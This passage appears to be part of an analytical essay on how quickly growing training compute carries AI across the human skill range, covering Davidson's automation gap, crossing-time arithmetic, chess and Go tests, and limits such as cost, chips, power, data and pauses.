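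Davidson accepts much of the argument. His published report includes the rising tide, and he says that results from a single domain underestimate the gap, especially in Go. He also offers a Go range that starts a bit below professional level and is half as wide, at 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs (2.5 at KataGo's slope). His table in the version the reviewer quotes gave about 4 OOMs for differences between domains, while the published table gives a lower bound of 3 and a best guess of 5.

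The averaging is also easier to defend because Davidson raises the low figures before he combines them. For example, his evidence from single domains gives about 4 OOMs for language and 1 for Go, but he adjusts this to a best guess of 5. If such adjustments are right, every line of evidence estimates the same quantity and an average makes sense. But he has no data on how large the adjustments should be, and the adjusted figures still range from 2.5 to 5. Taking the largest bound has a weakness too, because when all the bounds are rough guesses, the largest is likely to have the biggest upward error.

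Evidence from one domain can still make a very small gap unlikely. If AI that can barely do the easiest paid work in a domain can perform at least 20% of all tasks, the gap is at least as wide as the paid part of that domain's range. Language is also an unusually broad domain. Davidson argues that the full set of cognitive tasks isn't much broader than the set of language tasks, so his comparison of GPT models already covers some of the differences between tasks.

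### Estimates since 2023

Later work has mostly reused Davidson's gap. An informal 2025 update of his model kept his gaps of 2 OOMs between automating 1% and 20% of tasks and 4 OOMs between 20% and 100%. Its central scenario assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. These assumptions lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. A more aggressive scenario reduced the total gap between 1% and 100% from 6 OOMs to 4.5.

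Keeping the gap at 4 OOMs while lowering the requirement that much doesn't fit well with Davidson's own reasoning. He would expect a gap of 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation took 10^30 FLOP and about 4 if it took 10^36, so a straight line between those guesses gives about 3 OOMs at 2 × 10^32 FLOP. When he varied all the inputs in his simulations, the median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs, because some large gaps were incompatible with low requirements. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a median of 3 to 4 OOMs.

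Economists who model automation need this kind of estimate too. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation and economic growth affect each other, also uses the stock of effective compute to determine which tasks AI can automate.

METR's comparison of domains provides some newer evidence about how much cognitive tasks differ in difficulty for AI. The lag of 2.3 to 2.9 OOMs between software and visual computer use resembles the invented example, where the ranges are equally wide but start at different points. Both domains involve computer work, so the gap between the easiest and hardest cognitive tasks in the whole economy is probably larger.

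## How long growing compute takes to cross the range

The crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from novice to champion level at a task. If training compute grows by a steady g OOMs a year and the range is W OOMs wide, the crossing time in years is

T = W / g

Compute that grows by a factor of G a year grows by g = log10(G) OOMs a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 0.70 OOMs a year. At that rate, compute takes 3 / 0.70 ≈ 4.3 years to cross a range of 3 OOMs.

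If better algorithms cut the compute needed for every level of skill threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 OOMs, and crossing the same range takes only about 2.6 years. This calculation requires W to be the width measured with the method held fixed. A raw width taken from models of different years is already smaller because of algorithmic gains, so dividing it by 1.18 would count those gains twice.

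Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also estimates that effective compute is currently growing about 15-fold a year. His median guess is that it will grow by 6 orders of magnitude in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, which would cut the time to cross 3 orders of magnitude to half a year.

| Growth | OOMs a year | 1 OOM wide | 3 OOMs wide | 5 OOMs wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every two years | 0.15 | 6.6 years | 20 years | 33 years |
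| Compute grows 5× a year | 0.70 | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 7.2 years |
| Compute grows 5× and algorithms improve 3× a year | 1.18 | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| Greenblatt's guess after full automation | 6 | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months |

If compute alone grew 5-fold a year, it would take 3.3 years to cross the verbal GRE range of 2.3 OOMs and 6.4 years to cross the quantitative range of 4.5 OOMs. Effective compute growing by 1.18 OOMs a year would cross Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs in 3.4 years.

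The last row of the table is the most speculative. Greenblatt expects about five years of ordinary progress in that first year, all of it from better software. He defines full automation as the point where removing all but five or ten people would slow the research by less than 5%. The 6 OOMs may not arrive evenly over the year. A developer would have to fit several generations of models into the half-year, even though a large training run takes months. Greenblatt notes that this would favour shorter runs and smaller models.

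### How fast training compute is growing

The 5-fold annual trend describes models that ranked among the five largest by training compute at release. The compute used to train such models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, because developers have used more and better chips and trained for longer. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year, at which crossing 3 OOMs would take between 3.9 and 5.0 years. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, estimated 4- to 5-fold a year.

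The best models have not always followed this trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5-fold a year would have led to 56 times as much. Some developers trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these didn't clearly outperform the best rival models.

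Threefold growth in two and a half years is 0.19 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. At that rate, compute would take 16 years to cross a 3-OOM range. This would have been a poor forecast of how fast skill was rising, because developers were scaling up post-training instead. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, or 3 OOMs a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute crosses a range of 2 OOMs in eight months. But if post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it catches up with pre-training in those eight months, and after that it can't grow much faster than the whole training budget.

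Only outside guesses are available for the training compute of the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and later lowered this to 5 × 10^26. The lower figure assumes that Anthropic used a third of a data centre with 500,000 Amazon chips for three months, at about 30% of top speed. A commenter got 1.3 × 10^27 by assuming 300,000 of these chips, nearly twice as many as Greenblatt did, and 40% of top speed. Compared with Grok 4, these guesses imply anything from no growth to 2.6-fold growth, a range too wide to show whether the trend has continued.

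Estimates of developers' total compute are firmer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures of its data centres' power capacity to calculate that its compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. However, that total includes experiments and the compute for serving users, which took about half of it in 2025.

### When the growth rate changes

If g varies over time, the crossing ends when the accumulated growth equals the width:

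∫₀ᵀ g(t) dt = W

When growth varies from year to year, the crossing time is how long the yearly growth, in OOMs, takes to add up to the range's width, W. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year for two years and 2.5-fold a year after that. The first two years add 1.40 OOMs in total, and each later year adds 0.40. A 1-OOM range still takes 1.4 years to cross, but a 3-OOM range takes 2 + 1.60 / 0.40 ≈ 6.0 years instead of the 4.3 it would take at a constant 5-fold rate, and a 5-OOM range takes 11 years instead of 7.2.

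*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a similar effect on the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper uses OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that when compute growth slows, growth in task length slows by the same proportion. The slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed.

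Real growth could be less regular than in these examples. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov guesses the pre-training compute of each year's largest models from the power and chips that AI companies are likely to have. He assumes three months of pre-training at 40% of the chips' top speed.

| Year of model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Growth since 2026 (OOMs) |
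|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 0.66 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 1.19 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 1.79 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 1.89 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 2.23 |

On this path, compute that starts at the bottom of a 3-OOM range in 2026 is still 0.77 OOMs short of the top in 2031. If it continues to grow at the average rate of the last two years, 0.22 OOMs a year, the rest takes another 3.5 years. The whole crossing takes about 8.5 years, twice as long as at a steady 5-fold a year.

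### Testing the method on chess and Go

Chess and Go are useful tests because AI has already crossed the human range in both. AI Impacts gives these dates:

| Game | Beginner level | Above the best human | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |

The end of the chess crossing is fairly well documented. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, while Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it deserved a higher rating than his. Counting from 1957 to that match gives the four decades that Grace reported in 2015. The start date is much less certain. The rating of 800 for 1957 comes from a graph by Hans Moravec that gives no source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. The early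 Go dates rely on informed guesses, since programs didn't yet play in human tournaments.

To apply T = W / g to chess, we need the width in hardware. The ratings rose by about 2,100 points. At the 30 to 60 points per doubling that Grace gives for chess programs, this takes 35 to 70 doublings, or 10.5 to 21 OOMs. If hardware grew 100- to 1,000-fold a decade, g was between 0.2 and 0.3 OOMs a year, and hardware alone would have taken between 35 and 105 years:

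| Hardware growth per decade | Elo per doubling | Elo per decade from hardware | Years to gain 2,100 points | Points left for software over 49 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 30 | 200 | 105 | 1,120 |
| 100× | 60 | 400 | 53 | 150 |
| 1,000× | 30 | 300 | 70 | 640 |
| 1,000× | 60 | 600 | 35 | None |

The observed 49 years fall within this range, but a range this wide was likely to include them. Depending on the row, software must have contributed anywhere up to about 1,100 points. In the last row, hardware alone would have produced more progress than occurred, so at least one of that row's two assumptions must be too high.

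The chess programs also used their hardware mostly for search, so the chess result is weak evidence of how long a crossing in training compute takes. Grace suggested in 2015 that systems built more like the brain might cross faster. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimated that doubling a brain's size adds about 300 Elo points. At that rate, crossing the 2,100 points would take only seven doublings, or 7 to 11 years of the same hardware growth. She called the correlations she used problematic but suggestive.

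The formula fails more clearly in Go. The range from beginner to champion spans 1.1 OOMs on AlphaGo Zero's training curve, and Davidson's range from intermediate amateur to champion spans 5 OOMs at KataGo's slope. If compute grows by 0.2 to 0.3 OOMs a year, crossing those ranges should take between 4 and 25 years, but it actually took more than 30.

Part of the reason is that Go programs passed novice level with one method and champion level with another. AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner after 3 hours of training, by which time it had used about 10^21 FLOP. That is more compute than anyone could have used in 1987, when Go programs of a different kind were already beating beginners. We therefore can't work out the time between the two dates from the compute range of either method alone.

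### How one project can beat the trend

The formula assumes that compute for a task grows as fast as compute for the largest models. A neglected task can be far below what developers could afford, and one project can then raise its budget by several OOMs at once. If the budget jumps by J OOMs and then follows the trend,

T = (W − J) / g

When J is at least as large as W, this reaches zero, and the crossing takes only as long as the training run.

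AlphaGo Zero's smaller run, for example, crossed in 33 hours a range that had taken the field more than three decades.

Such a jump can be large. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs, while an amateur programmer might have had one, a difference of 3.3 OOMs. If hardware improves by 0.2 to 0.3 OOMs a year, someone who always worked with a single machine would wait 11 to 17 years for the same increase. At the speed assumed earlier for these GPUs, one of them would take about 11 years to perform the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that AlphaGo Zero used to reach AlphaGo Lee's level.

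It is hard to say how much of AlphaGo's sudden success came from its budget, because DeepMind changed the method at the same time. Earlier programs relied more on search, so the compute used by them isn't comparable with training compute. A larger budget helps only if the method keeps improving with more compute. A chess engine that gained 60 Elo points per doubling would need more than 10 orders of magnitude of extra hardware to go from beginner to champion, which no budget could provide at once.

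Jumps of this kind are still possible for neglected tasks. If the largest run for some task has used 10^22 FLOP, a run the size of Grok 4's would use 4.7 orders of magnitude more, enough to cross many of the estimated ranges. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, so a developer would need a reason to spend that much. Reinforcement learning on language models was recently in a similar position.

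The largest general models have no such reserve. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold increase would probably cost at least a thousand times more. Investors who are unsure of the returns are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one.

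### What could slow the crossing

Money is the easiest limit to quantify. According to Epoch AI, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Together these account for the 5-fold growth in compute. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, a training run would cost about $110 billion after 4.3 years, the time it takes to cross a 3-OOM range, and nearly $4 trillion after the 7.2 years it takes to cross a 5-OOM range. If training budgets stopped growing, better chips would add only 0.17 OOMs a year, and 3 OOMs would take 17 years.

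So far, developers' income has grown quickly enough to support large increases in spending. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But the industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI argues that if the leading developers come to use most of the world's AI chips, this spending will have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing 4-fold a year. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

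The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Leading developers can outpace chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even taking all of it would give them only 0.7 to 0.8 OOMs, or little more than a year of growth in training compute at the current rate. They could also get a one-time gain by moving chips from experiments and serving customers to their largest training runs.

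Power supply and construction time limit how soon new chips can be used. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's findings, says that no data centre is likely to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Developers can get round the limits of a single site by training across several. OpenAI's total power capacity tripled to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, somewhat more slowly than before.

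Projects also take longer as they get bigger, because developers eventually need new power plants and chip factories. In 2025, Epoch AI guessed that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. It projected that OpenAI would go from $15 billion of compute to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 on the existing trend, but around 2035 with these delays, which would double the time needed to grow by 1.8 OOMs. This projection covers a laboratory's total compute, and Epoch AI expected that training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two.

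Part of the growth in compute has come from longer training runs, which may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, a developer would gain more by starting later with better chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and a 3-OOM range would take 5.4 years to cross.

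If data ran short, compute could keep growing, but each OOM would add less skill. Nesov assumes that developers have up to 200 trillion tokens of unique training data. He estimates that a 2026 model can use 160 trillion of them, but that a 2027 model would ideally train on 350 trillion and a 2031 model on 3,000 trillion. Developers could make up the difference by repeating the data and building larger models than would otherwise be ideal. Nesov expects compute to grow 15-fold from 2026 to 2028 and a more efficient model design to double the benefit to 30-fold. He guesses that the data shortage would then reduce the benefit to about 20-fold, a loss of 0.18 OOMs. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed 200 trillion tokens, and one commenter replied that the laboratories may have much more.

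A deliberate pause in training sets g to zero while it lasts. A six-month pause adds six months to the crossing if growth then resumes at the old rate from where it stopped. The delay could be shorter if developers keep installing chips during the pause. If their total compute grows 4-fold a year, it doubles in those six months, and the next training run can be twice as large as it could have been before the pause. Epoch AI similarly pointed out that developers kept building data centres while training compute grew slowly after GPT-4, so the size of training runs could catch up quickly. A pause that also stopped construction would be harder to make up for, since a large data centre takes about two years to build.
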